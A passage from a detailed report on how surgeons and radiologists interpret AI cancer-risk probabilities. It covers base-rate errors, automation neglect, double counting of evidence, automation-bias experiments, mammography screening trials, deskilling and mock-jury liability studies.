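| Breast cancer, mammogram | 5% (0.2% to 0.3%) | 50% (3% to 9%) | 5% (below 0.05%) |
| Pneumonia, chest X-ray | 80% (25% to 42%) | 95% (46% to 65%) | 50% (10% to 19%) |
| Poor blood supply to the heart, exercise test | 10% (1% to 4.4%) | 70% (2% to 11%) | 5% (0.4% to 2.5%) |
| Urinary infection, urine culture | 20% (0% to 1%) | 80% (0% to 8.3%) | 5% (0% to 0.1%) |

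The practitioners' bigger mistake was their starting estimate of a 5% probability of cancer, which was about twenty times too high. They overestimated the effect of a positive mammogram by much less. Their answers imply that it multiplies the odds of cancer by about 44, while published figures range from 13 to 33. Applying the published multipliers to a 5% starting estimate still gives a probability of 41% to 63%, whereas applying the practitioners' own multiplier to 0.25% gives 10%, which is almost right.

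After a negative mammogram, doctors' median estimate of the probability of cancer stayed at 5%, when it should have fallen to about 1% or less. This is a bad sign for the breast and ovarian models described above, which can spare women surgery only if doctors are willing to be reassured by a low probability.

Morgan and colleagues also asked about a hypothetical test with a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 95%, for a disease that one person in 1,000 has. Testing 1,000 people would produce one true positive and about 50 false ones, so a positive result means a 2% chance of disease, but the median answer was 95%. A surgeon who hears that a model is "95% accurate" and concludes that her patient has a 95% chance of cancer makes much the same mistake.

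*Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results* reports a similar survey of 414 family doctors in Istanbul. Their estimates were too high in all six cases, which included screening for breast, cervical and colorectal cancer.

Surgeons may do better, because cancer is much more common among their patients and because the community doctors in the lung nodule studies estimated risk better than the calculators did. A surgeon also doesn't need a starting estimate if the model is calibrated in her own clinic, because its output already reflects how common cancer is there. She makes the same error, though, if she treats an output of 60% as a new test result and combines it with an inflated estimate of her own.

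### Radiologists with and without AI probabilities

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on how doctors use a model's probabilities. In it, 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients at Stanford. For each patient, the radiologist marked the probability of various findings on a slider and decided whether each finding needed treatment or follow-up.

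The researchers varied whether radiologists saw two kinds of extra information with an X-ray. One was probabilities from CheXpert, a neural network trained on about 224,000 chest X-rays. The other was the patient's clinical history, including the treating doctor's notes and laboratory results, which CheXpert does not use. Every radiologist read some X-rays with neither, some with one and some with both.

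Most of the radiologists (159) saw each patient only once. Another 33 read the same 60 cases four times, at least two weeks apart so that they would forget the earlier readings. The remaining 35 read 50 cases without the AI and then again with it. In these two smaller groups, the researchers could compare each radiologist's estimates for the same patient with and without the AI's probability.

There is no definitive test for most findings on a chest X-ray, so the researchers used the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists as the correct answer. The main results cover cloudy areas in the lungs and abnormalities of the heart or the centre of the chest, and neither of these broad findings is a diagnosis of cancer.

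The AI had an AUC of 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw the AI's probabilities, the average gap between their estimates and the AI's shrank by 18%, but their estimates were no more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history reduced their average error by 4%. The researchers offered some radiologists, chosen at random, a bonus for accuracy, but it made no significant difference.

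On average, gains in some cases cancelled out losses in others. Radiologists did better with the AI when its output was below 20%, and worse when it was roughly 20% to 60%. About half (48%) improved overall. Experience and unaided accuracy did not predict who would benefit, although Agarwal and colleagues cite a later analysis in which radiologists who judged their own accuracy well gained more.

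In the lung nodule reader study, by contrast, every doctor improved with the software, perhaps because they had no clinical information of their own to combine with the score.

### Automation neglect

To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with a person who updates correctly by Bayes' theorem. Such a person starts with the odds of disease based on her own information and multiplies them by the likelihood ratio of the AI's output. On the log scale this becomes a sum, and the researchers gave each part a weight:

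log-odds with the AI = d × log-odds without the AI + b × log of the likelihood ratio

A doctor updates correctly if b and d are both 1 and the likelihood ratio counts only what the AI adds to her own information. Automation neglect means that b is smaller than d, so she gives the AI's evidence too little weight compared with her own. In the best-fitting version of the formula, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88.

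Suppose a surgeon used the radiologists' weights in a clinic where half of the lesions are cancer. Her own estimate is 60%, or odds of 1.5. A calibrated model's output is 99%, which has a likelihood ratio of 99. The correct probability is 99% if she knows nothing that the model doesn't, and slightly higher if her evidence is independent of the model's. With the radiologists' weights, her odds would be 1.5^0.88 × 99^0.26, or about 4.7, which is a probability of 83%.

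With a treatment threshold of 20%, this makes no difference, since she operates either way. It matters more for a dangerous operation, as in the earlier example with a threshold of 80%. A biopsy was worthwhile there only between 55% and 87%, so the surgeon would order one at 83% but not at 99%. A negative result would lower her estimate from 83% to 33%, and she would leave the lesion alone, even though the true probability would still be 91%, which is high enough to operate.

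The 83% figure is an extrapolation, because few of the AI's outputs were above 80% and the researchers capped the radiologists' estimates at 95% when they fitted the formula. The general tendency toward automation neglect has more support. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an economics experiment on how people respond to AI recommendations, also found it, even though the AI was often more accurate than the people it advised.

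Automation neglect can't explain why some AI outputs made the radiologists perform worse. A doctor who gives good evidence too little weight still adjusts her estimate in the right direction, so she should do at least slightly better than she would without it. Agarwal and colleagues therefore looked for another error.

### Counting the same scan twice

The radiologists and the AI were looking at the same X-ray, so a shadow that raised a radiologist's estimate probably raised the AI's output too. When it did, the output partly repeated evidence the radiologist had already counted. The radiologists seem to have treated the output as entirely new evidence, which Agarwal and colleagues call "signal dependence neglect".

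Suppose a doctor reads a scan and thinks that the probability of cancer is 60%. A model reads the same scan and also gives 60%. If both relied on the same features, the answer is still 60%. A doctor who treats the two readings as independent will get a higher figure, and the table shows how much higher:

| Share of lesions that are cancer in this clinic | Correct answer if both used the same information | If the doctor treats the readings as independent | The same error with the radiologists' weights |
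|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 69% | 61% |
| 10% | 60% | 95% | 74% |

The error is worse where cancer is rarer. Going from 10% to 60% takes evidence strong enough to multiply the odds by 13.5, and the doctor applies that factor twice. Automation neglect partly offsets the error because she gives the second reading less weight. Even so, 74% is above both lung nodule cut-offs for surgery (65% and 70%), while 60% is below them.

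Double counting can also move a doctor's estimate in the wrong direction. In the clinic where a tenth of the lesions are cancer, suppose the model's output is 40% instead of 60%. That output is based on the same scan and is lower than the doctor's own estimate of 60%, so she should probably lower hers. But 40% is well above 10%, so it looks like further evidence of cancer. With the radiologists' weights, she would raise her estimate to 69%.

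Agarwal and colleagues saw this pattern in their data. When the AI's output was between 20% and 60%, the radiologists' average estimate went up, although correct updating would have lowered it. Double counting was expected to push the radiologist the wrong way in 22.5% of readings, and in those readings the AI increased the average error by about 4 percentage points.

Radiologists lowered their estimates when the AI was confident that nothing was wrong, so the data also don't fit the explanation that fear of being sued makes them willing to raise an estimate after seeing the AI's output but unwilling to lower it. The case for double counting still depends on a statistical model that the researchers had not registered in advance, but the finding that the AI made some readings worse comes from a simple comparison of readings with and without the AI.

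Surgeons are at least as much at risk of double counting evidence as radiologists. A surgeon may have the model's output, the radiologist's report and her own impression of the scan, all at about 60%. In a clinic where half of the lesions are cancer, treating these as three independent opinions would give a probability of 77%. Agreement between readers adds some information, since each makes some mistakes that the others don't, but it added little in this experiment, where the best possible combination of radiologist and AI had an AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.85 for the AI alone.

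The surgeon should therefore start with the calibrated output and adjust it only for information the model did not have, such as an old scan or a biopsy. If an old scan shows growth that is three times as common in cancers as in benign lesions of the same appearance, the odds of cancer rise from 1.5 to 4.5, and the probability rises from 60% to 82%. To make this adjustment, she has to know what the model's inputs were, which she cannot learn from the percentage alone.

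A doctor who writes down her own estimate before seeing the AI's output will know how far the output has moved her, but this won't correct the errors by itself. Agarwal and colleagues found both errors in data that included 35 radiologists who read every patient without the AI first.

The researchers also worked out who should read which X-rays if radiologists keep making these errors. The best choice was usually the AI alone or the radiologist alone, and seldom both together. Surgeons can't adopt this division of work directly, because somebody has to weigh the probability of cancer against the patient's fitness and wishes. A hospital could still withhold outputs in a range where they make its doctors less accurate, but it would have to find that range with its own model and patients. The chest X-ray results don't settle whether to withhold a cancer output of 60%, which is on the border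 between a range where the AI did harm and one where it may have helped. There were too few cases to tell for 99%.

### Surgeons change their estimates more than their decisions

In a randomised trial published in the *Annals of Surgery* in 2016, Sacks and colleagues gave surgeons the same written cases and gave half of them the results of a surgical risk calculator as well. Those who saw the results gave risk estimates closer to the calculator's and to one another's, but they were no more or less willing to operate. The calculator predicted complications, not cancer, so the trial tested how surgeons respond to a probability of harm from surgery.

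At a conference in 2023, Ray Tan presented a similar experiment with urologists, *The effect of visual and numeric risk information on surgeon behavior*. His team designed a visual display of risks and tested it on written cases, including a man with intermediate-risk prostate cancer and another with high-risk prostate cancer. According to UroToday, the surgeons' estimates of the risk in each case varied widely. Seeing the risk information reduced this variation but did not substantially change what they recommended. Tan interpreted this to mean that surgeons decide largely by intuition and that current risk tools mostly reinforce a decision they have already made.

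The title of a follow-up study, *Gist overrides numeric risk perception in surgical decision-making*, makes a stronger claim. Gist is the general impression a person takes from a number, such as "probably cancer" or "too dangerous". If surgeons act on the gist, outputs of 60% and 75% may lead to the same decision, even though a guideline's cut-off lies between them. An output of 99% probably has a different gist from 60%, so it is more likely to change what a surgeon does.

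This evidence is suggestive but limited. The urology results come from conference abstracts, and the men already had a cancer diagnosis, so the numbers could not have been the chance that a lesion was malignant. An unchanged decision can also be correct. If the treatment threshold is 20%, a display that narrows surgeons' estimates from 40–90% to 55–70% should not change any recommendations. A better test would use cases close to the threshold and record each surgeon's threshold beforehand. None of these three studies appears to have done that.

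The surgeons' results may well apply to cancer probabilities, since the lung nodule readers also converged more on risk than on what to do next.

Surgeons also say they expect more from AI when it bears on treatment. Pecqueux, Riediger and colleagues (2022), in *The use and future perspective of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 161 surgeons in Germany. Of these, 41% wanted AI that screens for disease, including telling benign tumours from malignant ones, to perform at least as well as a specialist with more than 15 years of experience. For AI that supports treatment decisions, such as whether to operate, 59% wanted that standard. A cancer probability is a screening result, but it also supports a treatment decision when a surgeon acts on it. Some surgeons may therefore accept the probability as a diagnosis but give it less weight when deciding whether to operate.

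### Percentages, categories and confidence scores

Developers can show the same result as a percentage, a category, a range or a statement about how often the model is right. Nobody seems to know which leads surgeons to better decisions. Bräuner and colleagues, who developed a display for hospital cancer conferences, write that formal research on how presentation affects decisions is lacking.

*Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), the closest experiment on a cancer task, tested the effect of showing an AI's confidence in breast cancer diagnosis. When the confidence score was low, participants trusted the AI less, agreed with it less often and took longer to decide. A high score did not significantly increase trust or agreement, but was associated with slightly worse performance. The AI was right only about 80% of the time, so participants may have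 relied on it too much when its score was high. If so, showing 99% could do harm unless the developers have checked that outputs of 99% are almost always right.

Categories hide differences that can matter for surgery. The slider in the chest X-ray experiment had labels that radiologists often use in reports. "Possible" covered 50% to 70%, so it included probabilities on both sides of the American lung nodule cut-off of 65%. "Highly unlikely" covered anything below 10%, so women with a 1% and a 9% chance of cancer would get the same label. A surgeon who receives only a category should ask for the probability behind it.

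An AI result may also change how sure a doctor feels without changing the category they assign. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* describes radiology trainees who read mammograms and then reread them with AI. They changed their category on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion for breast images, in 9.7% of readings. Their confidence changed in 19.2%, and it rose far more often than it fell. No group reread the mammograms without AI, so the second look may account for some of these changes. If the AI did raise their confidence, that would be consistent with double counting, in which doctors become surer because a model has read the same image.

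Statements about reliability have been tested less with doctors. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 175 university students sorted made-up tissue samples with help from an AI. The researchers told some students that the AI was wrong 20% of the time, told others that it was right 80% of the time, and gave the rest no information. The warning about errors made students less likely to pick up the AI's bias. Because the two statements are equivalent, a manufacturer may be able to influence how critically people use its product through wording alone. However, students judging coloured cells are a poor substitute for surgeons, and the effect could be much smaller in people with training.

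A range, such as 45% to 75% instead of 60%, would at least show how uncertain the estimate is. The range alone should not make a surgeon more reluctant to operate, because the treatment threshold formula uses only the average probability. If the range averages 60% and the threshold is 20%, operating is still the better choice. A wide range is a reason to look for more information if another test could bring the probability below the threshold.

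## Experiments on following a wrong AI output

In the chest X-ray experiment, radiologists on average gave the AI's output too little weight (automation neglect). Other experiments test for automation bias, which is following a wrong output. The same doctor can make both errors, giving too little weight to most correct outputs but still following a few wrong ones.

### How researchers measure automation bias

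Researchers show doctors some wrong AI outputs and compare the doctors' accuracy on those cases with a baseline. The measured drop in accuracy depends on which baseline they use. Suppose a radiologist is right on 70% of scans without AI, 80% when the AI is right and 50% when it is wrong. Her accuracy with wrong outputs is 30 percentage points lower than with correct outputs and 20 points lower than without AI. Only the 20-point drop measures the harm of having the AI.

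A stricter method is to count only the cases in which the doctor's first answer was right, the AI output was wrong and the doctor then changed to the wrong answer. Researchers call such a case a negative consultation.

The direction of the AI's error also matters, because a surgeon who accepts a false alarm may remove a benign lesion, while one who accepts false reassurance may leave a cancer in place. Some experiments report only an average over the two kinds of error.

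### Mammograms with a wrong category

In the best-known experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

When the AI suggested the correct category, radiologists at every level of experience chose it about 80% of the time. On the 12 mammograms where the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category 20% of the time, moderately experienced ones 25% and very experienced ones 46%. Inexperienced radiologists were also more likely than the others to follow suggestions that were too high, which can lead to false alarms.

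These numbers probably overstate the harm in practice. Nobody read the mammograms without suggestions, so the fall of up to 60 points includes the benefit of correct suggestions as well as the harm of wrong ones. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI and clinical reasoning, notes that the AI was simulated and that the first ten suggestions were used to establish its credibility. A wrong BI-RADS category also does not always mean a missed cancer or an unneeded biopsy, since neighbouring categories can lead to similar care.

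### False alarms and false reassurance

Unlike Dratsch's study, one from July 2026 also measured how readers performed without AI. Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham had ten readers interpret 60 mammograms without AI and again six weeks later with a commercial AI product, according to *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a report on the radiology news site AuntMinnie. The software had missed 14 of the 40 cancers and had marked something suspicious on 14 of the 20 normal mammograms.

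On the cancers that the software had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. But on the normal mammograms that the software had wrongly marked, their specificity rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it. Six of the ten readers wanted to recall one healthy woman when they read her mammogram without AI, but only two did with AI, although the software had marked three areas. The marks had scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100, so the readers may have found the low scores reassuring.

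Eye tracking showed that readers looked slightly less carefully at the missed cancers when they had AI, with 0.44 fixations a second instead of 0.47. The fixation rate fell by about 6%, while sensitivity fell by nearly half. Readers may therefore have seen many of these cancers but dismissed them, which would be harder to prevent than a failure to look.

Other readers do accept false alarms. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, bulges in an artery, on brain scans with and without AI marks. Inexperienced readers called 19 of 30 readings normal without AI, but only 7 of 30 when the AI had raised a false alarm. Very experienced readers called 19 of 30 normal with and without the false alarm.

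The experiment closest to this report's subject appeared in October 2026 in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues gave 20 radiology residents written reports of 15 invented breast cases. Each report included the AI's estimate of the cancer risk as a percentage and a sentence interpreting it. Each resident saw some cases with a reasonable estimate and others with an estimate that was wrong by 33 to 80 percentage points.

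The table compares these results. The residents decided on the next step, such as a biopsy or a repeat scan.

| Readers | Baseline | Right when the AI wrongly suggested disease | Right when the AI wrongly suggested no disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammogram readers | no AI | 21% → 39% | 71% → 39% |
| Inexperienced aneurysm readers | no AI | 63% → 23% | not reported |
| Very experienced aneurysm readers | no AI | 63% → 63% | not reported |
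| Early-stage breast residents | correct AI | 76% → 48% | 92% → 48% |
| Advanced breast residents | correct AI | 92% → 92% | 88% → 96% |

False reassurance did more damage than false alarms in both breast experiments, excluding the advanced residents. This fits how readers use a scan, since they can check a spot the AI has marked but have nothing specific to check when it marks nothing. But each of the residents' figures comes from only about 25 readings, and the residents read written case descriptions, so they didn't have to find a tumour in an image. The advanced residents had all completed a rotation in breast imaging, and their resistance to wrong percentages may depend on having a clear written description.

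### Skin lesions and four kinds of output

*Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues, 2020) tested whether the form of the output matters. The study recruited 302 people from 41 countries, most of them dermatologists or dermatologists in training. They diagnosed images of skin lesions, choosing among seven diagnoses, then answered again after seeing one of four kinds of support: the AI's probability for each diagnosis, its probability that the lesion was malignant, similar images with known diagnoses, or the share of other people who had chosen each diagnosis.

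Seeing a probability for every diagnosis raised accuracy from 63.6% to 77.0%. Seeing only the probability of malignancy didn't improve accuracy, but the task was to name one of seven diagnoses, and a cancer probability can't be used to tell one benign lesion from another. The researchers point out that it may still be useful for deciding whether to take a biopsy.

In a second experiment with 155 people, the researchers took images that the AI had classified correctly and switched its probabilities to favour a random wrong diagnosis. The median change in accuracy was a gain of 9.5 percentage points with the ordinary outputs and a loss of 6.3 points with the switched ones. Experts also lost accuracy with the switched outputs.

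The 6-point loss in Tschandl and colleagues' study is far smaller than the 60-point loss in Dratsch's, partly because it was measured against people's own first answers. Tschandl's participants had also committed to a diagnosis before seeing the output, and they had not just seen the AI get ten cases right in a row. The two studies differ in too many ways to tell how much each of these differences mattered.

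### Pathologists under time pressure

The clearest count of reversals comes from pathology. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024), Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues had 28 pathology staff, nearly all pathologists, estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the participants estimated it again for the same images with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown.

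Some genetic tests on tumours are reliable only if the sample contains enough tumour, so the researchers counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25% tumour. The pathologists made 560 estimates with AI. In 67 of these, they moved their first answer to the AI's side of that threshold, correcting a wrong answer 29 times and abandoning a right one 38 times.

The 38 negative consultations are 7% of the 560 estimates, and the researchers call this the rate of automation bias. It understates how often pathologists who were initially right followed a wrong output, because the 560 include estimates where the AI was right or the first answer was wrong. If, for example, the AI was wrong and the pathologist initially right in 110 estimates, pathologists would have followed the wrong output in 35% of them.

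The pathologists' average error fell from about 14 percentage points to 12 with the AI, but at the 25% line, following it changed nine more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. A model that gives cancer probabilities could likewise bring surgeons' estimates closer to the truth on average and still put more patients on the wrong side of a treatment threshold. However, nobody in the experiment repeated the task without AI, and estimates of tumour cells vary a lot, so some of the 67 switches would probably have happened anyway.

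Time pressure did not change the number of negative consultations, which was 19 both with and without the countdown. The average error in those cases was larger with the countdown (28 points, compared with 19 points without it), and the researchers conclude that time pressure makes automation bias more severe. With 19 cases in each group and a wide spread of errors, this difference could easily be due to chance.

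All the estimates together give better evidence. In the extended analysis, *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) calculated how much weight the pathologists gave the AI's estimate and their own earlier one. Without the countdown, the weights were 0.41 for the AI's estimate and 0.57 for their own. With it, they were 0.48 and 0.50. A surgeon deciding while the patient is under anaesthetic may therefore rely more on an output than she would in clinic, but this is a cautious extrapolation from a ten-second countdown, which the researchers admit is unlike real workload pressure.

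### Have surgeons been tested?

No experiment appears to have given surgeons deliberately wrong cancer probabilities. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, a white paper from the American surgical society SAGES, warns that surgeons may defer to an incorrect recommendation without enough scrutiny, but it bases this warning mainly on what is known about human judgement in general.

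The closest evidence comes from heart surgery. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* describes a study by Leon and colleagues in which surgeons rated five language models' answers to 15 complex cases and could revise their ratings after reading experts' answers. They changed 7.6% of ratings from favourable to unfavourable and 2.6% from unfavourable to favourable. The surgeons had evidently accepted some plausible but wrong reasoning at first. However, they were rating the models' answers and had not made their own plan for a patient.

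### Screening with an AI that is mostly right

Although wrong outputs can mislead doctors this much, AI improved cancer screening in the largest randomised test, a Swedish trial of 105,934 women called MASAI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other, an AI determined whether one or two radiologists should read it, and also marked suspicious areas.

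The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a clear mammogram and before the next one is due. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The confidence interval runs from 35% fewer with AI to 18% more, so the trial shows that any increase was less than 20%, the margin set in advance, but not that AI reduces interval cancers. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

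*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, a review, adds that about 90% of the mammograms in the AI group were each read by only one radiologist, which cut the reading work by 44%. It also describes higher detection rates with AI in German and Danish programmes, although neither was a randomised trial. AJMC (2026), a trade journal, lists some limits of MASAI: it took place in one country, covered one round of screening, and might have had different results with less experienced radiologists.

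The automation bias seen in the laboratory is compatible with the better result in MASAI, because the overall effect depends on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose that, among 1,000 women with breast cancer, readers find 71% of the cancers without AI and 39% of those the AI has missed, as in the Nottingham study. With AI, they also find 90% of the cancers it has marked, though this figure is an assumption. If the AI misses 20% of cancers, readers find 64 fewer of the 200 it missed (78 instead of 142) and 152 more of the 800 it marked (720 instead of 568). Overall, they find 88 more cancers, even with the same automation bias as in the laboratory.

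| Share of cancers the AI misses | Lost through false reassurance | Gained through correct marks | Net change per 1,000 cancers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 32 | 171 | +139 |
| 20% | 64 | 152 | +88 |
| 30% | 96 | 133 | +37 |
| 40% | 128 | 114 | −14 |

On these figures, the AI does harm once it misses more than 37% of cancers. That threshold falls to 22% if readers find only 80% of the marked cancers. Laboratory studies use a high error rate because they need enough wrong outputs to analyse. The software had missed 35% of the cancers in the Nottingham set, and 30% of the cases in Dratsch's main set had wrong suggestions.

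A hospital can be near the break-even point without knowing it. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, tested one commercial product on 22,673 Swiss mammograms from three makes of machine. At a single cut-off, it missed about 10% of the cancers on Siemens and GE machines but 34% (12 of 35) on Philips machines, where its scores were much lower. By the calculation above, the software would bring a large gain on Siemens and GE machines and almost none on Philips machines. Using a separate cut-off for each make reduced the share of cancers missed on Philips machines only to 23%.

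The table simplifies by treating automation bias as fixed. Doctors who rarely see an AI make a mistake may trust it more, so each mistake could be harder to catch in practice than in a laboratory where three in ten outputs are wrong.

### When doctors dismiss a correct flag

Doctors can also make mistakes by rejecting a correct AI output. In many European screening programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram. If either sees something suspicious, a consensus panel decides whether to recall the woman. If an AI flags a mammogram that both radiologists consider normal, the panel can dismiss the flag.

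Blum and colleagues give some idea of how often dismissing an AI flag would be a mistake. Radiologists in the Swiss programme had worked without the AI, and 15 women were diagnosed with cancer within a year of a mammogram that had not led to a diagnosis. The AI would have flagged ten of the 15. It would have flagged about 4,200 mammograms in all, including 99 from women whose cancer the programme found anyway. Among the other 4,100, the ten cancers amount to about one in 400, so a panel that dismissed all of these flags would be right more than 99% of the time but would still miss ten cancers.

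It is also uncertain whether recalling the ten women would have led to a diagnosis, as assumed in the simulation. Radiologists had recalled five of the 15 at the time, but those cancers were found only later. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that Google's mammography AI detected 25% of interval cancers in British data, well below the ten out of 15 in Switzerland. The British researchers followed women for 39 months, so their count probably includes more cancers that were too small to see on the first mammogram.

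There is little evidence on real dismissals of AI outputs. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* studied second readers whose first reader was either an AI or a person. The second readers dismissed a small number of correct AI flags. After a wrong first opinion, their odds of reaching the right decision were about twice as high when the opinion came from the AI as when it came from a person. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI (80.8% against 85.0%) because the AI's cut-off produced too many false alarms.

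The same study cites ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish trial in which an AI replaced one of the two radiologists. Cancer detection stayed about the same, but 38% more cases went to arbitration. When there are more flags, panels dismiss more of them, and a panel that sees hundreds of false alarms for each extra cancer will struggle to take the next flag seriously.

### Losing the skill to disagree

A doctor can overrule a wrong output only if she can still judge the case without it. To study this, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after four Polish centres introduced AI for finding polyps. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

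A 6-point fall among experienced endoscopists is worrying, but the study can't establish that AI caused it. It was observational and had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI over the same months. The patients or the workload may have differed between the two periods. Three months also seems a short time to lose a skill built up over thousands of procedures. The doctors may have become less attentive because they were used to the computer monitoring the screen with them, which would explain the result equally well and would probably be easier to reverse.

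Vaishya and Vaish (2026), in *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery*, consider the colonoscopy finding consistent with skills fading through disuse. They worry most about trainees, who may learn to check an answer without learning to produce one. For cancer probabilities, the concern is that future surgeons will seldom have estimated a nodule's risk themselves, though nobody has measured whether this happens.

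### Do the proposed remedies work?

Vaishya and Vaish want trainees to reach their own conclusion before they see the AI's, and to take regular tests with the AI switched off. People in Tschandl's experiment answered first and still lost accuracy when the AI's output was wrong, so recording a first answer does not prevent people from switching to a wrong one. It may make the loss smaller, but testing this would require an experiment that randomly assigns whether people answer before or after they see the AI's output.

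**Explanations.** Along with the AI's number, Rosbach's pathologists saw the cells it had counted and example images to explain its reasoning, yet they still abandoned 38 right answers. No group worked without the explanations, so we can't tell whether they helped somewhat, but they were clearly not enough to prevent these errors.

Dratsch suggested to RSNA that displaying the probability of each output could reduce automation bias. This can work only if wrong outputs tend to have low probabilities. Tschandl and colleagues found that people switched to the AI's diagnosis more often when the AI gave it a much higher probability than it gave theirs. Switching is sensible in such cases if the model is calibrated, but dangerous if it is confidently wrong. The early-stage residents in the October 2026 study saw a percentage with every case and were misled by it.

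**Experience and warnings.** Experience helped in every study that measured it, though very experienced radiologists still misread more than half of Dratsch's wrongly labelled mammograms. Rosbach and colleagues found that experienced pathologists relied less on the AI, while pathologists who felt more confident after seeing its output relied on it more. So a surgeon's certainty after reading an output is poor evidence that she has checked it. Warning students about the AI's error rate helped in the experiment with made-up tissue samples, but the review *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites a study in which clinicians followed wrong advice on chest X-rays even after the researchers told them that the system was unreliable.

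The evidence is most encouraging for using a second reader, because second readers caught the AI's errors more readily than errors made by a colleague. The benefit depends on the second reader being independent.

A hospital can also change the software instead of how doctors use it. The Nottingham team recommends that manufacturers set their cut-offs to avoid false reassurance, since readers seem able to dismiss false alarms. It also recommends against adding so many marks that reading slows down. Readers spent 34 seconds on a mammogram with four or more marks and 25 seconds on one with none. The advice is less clear-cut for surgeons, because a false alarm that nobody dismisses leads to an operation.

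### Is a wrong 99% harder to resist than a wrong 60%?

The first good reason to expect this is arithmetic. Rosbach and colleagues cite a study in which general practitioners, given an AI's estimate of cancer risk, moved on average 54% of the way from their own estimate towards it. A doctor who started at 30% and moved that far would end at 46% after an output of 60%, and at 67% after an output of 99%. Only the 67% estimate is above the American cut-off for lung surgery.

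A 99% output also takes far more evidence to overturn than a 60% output. If a surgeon believes the output, a finding that is 1.5 times as common in benign lesions as in cancers lowers a 60% probability of cancer to 50%, but lowering a 99% probability to 50% takes a finding that is 99 times as common in benign lesions. She also gets little practice in doubting a calibrated model's 99% outputs, because only about one in 100 of those lesions is benign. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* also points out that a precise-looking probability can seem more certain than the data behind it.

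A surgeon is also less likely to catch the error before operating, because an output of 99% gives less reason to order a biopsy than one of 60%. The pathologist who examines the removed tissue may be the first to discover the mistake.

No experiment seems to have tested directly whether a wrong 99% misleads surgeons more than a wrong 60%. The closest evidence is Tschandl's finding that people switched more often towards high probabilities, but it came from the AI's ordinary outputs, and the images with high probabilities may have differed in other ways. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues used wrong percentages of many sizes but did not report whether the larger ones misled more residents. A proper test would show surgeons the same benign lesions, randomly labelled 60% or 99%, and count how many they chose to remove without a biopsy.

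## Mock-jury studies: how blame changes when a doctor disagrees with AI

A doctor who ignores a correct AI output may face more blame than one who misses the same cancer without AI. Court records can't yet show whether this is true, because malpractice claims take years and most settle before a jury hears them. The head of the largest doctor-owned malpractice insurer in the United States, Richard Anderson of The Doctors Company, has seen almost no lawsuits involving AI so far, according to KevinMD's *Why AI has outpaced medical malpractice law* (2026).

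Researchers therefore invent a case, vary one or two details at random and ask members of the public to judge the doctor. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) point out in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* that the answers matter even for claims that settle, because both sides negotiate with a likely verdict in mind.

### A missed brain bleed and a missed lung cancer

Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues at Brown University published the best-known of these experiments in *NEJM AI* in May 2025. The 1,334 participants each read about one radiologist who was being sued. 652 of them read that the radiologist had missed bleeding in the brain on a CT scan, and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. The other 682 read that the radiologist had missed lung cancer on a CT scan, and the patient died.

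The researchers randomly assigned participants to five versions of each case. In one version the radiologist worked without AI. In two the AI had also missed the abnormality, and in two it had flagged it. Participants then said whether the radiologist had met the duty of care, and a "no" counted as siding with the patient. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the results for every group:

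| What participants read | Sided with the patient, brain bleed | Sided with the patient, lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, error rate given | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI flagged it, error rate given | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Compared with no AI, an AI flag lowered the share of mock jurors siding with the radiologist from 44% to 27% in the bleed case and from 35% to 21% in the cancer case. The share siding with the patient rose by the same 17 and 14 percentage points, more than chance would usually produce. When the AI made the same mistake as the radiologist, it did not clearly protect the radiologist, since the small differences from the group without AI could easily be chance. Bernstein told Brown University (2025) that missing something the AI correctly finds could be worse for a radiologist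 than missing it with no AI.

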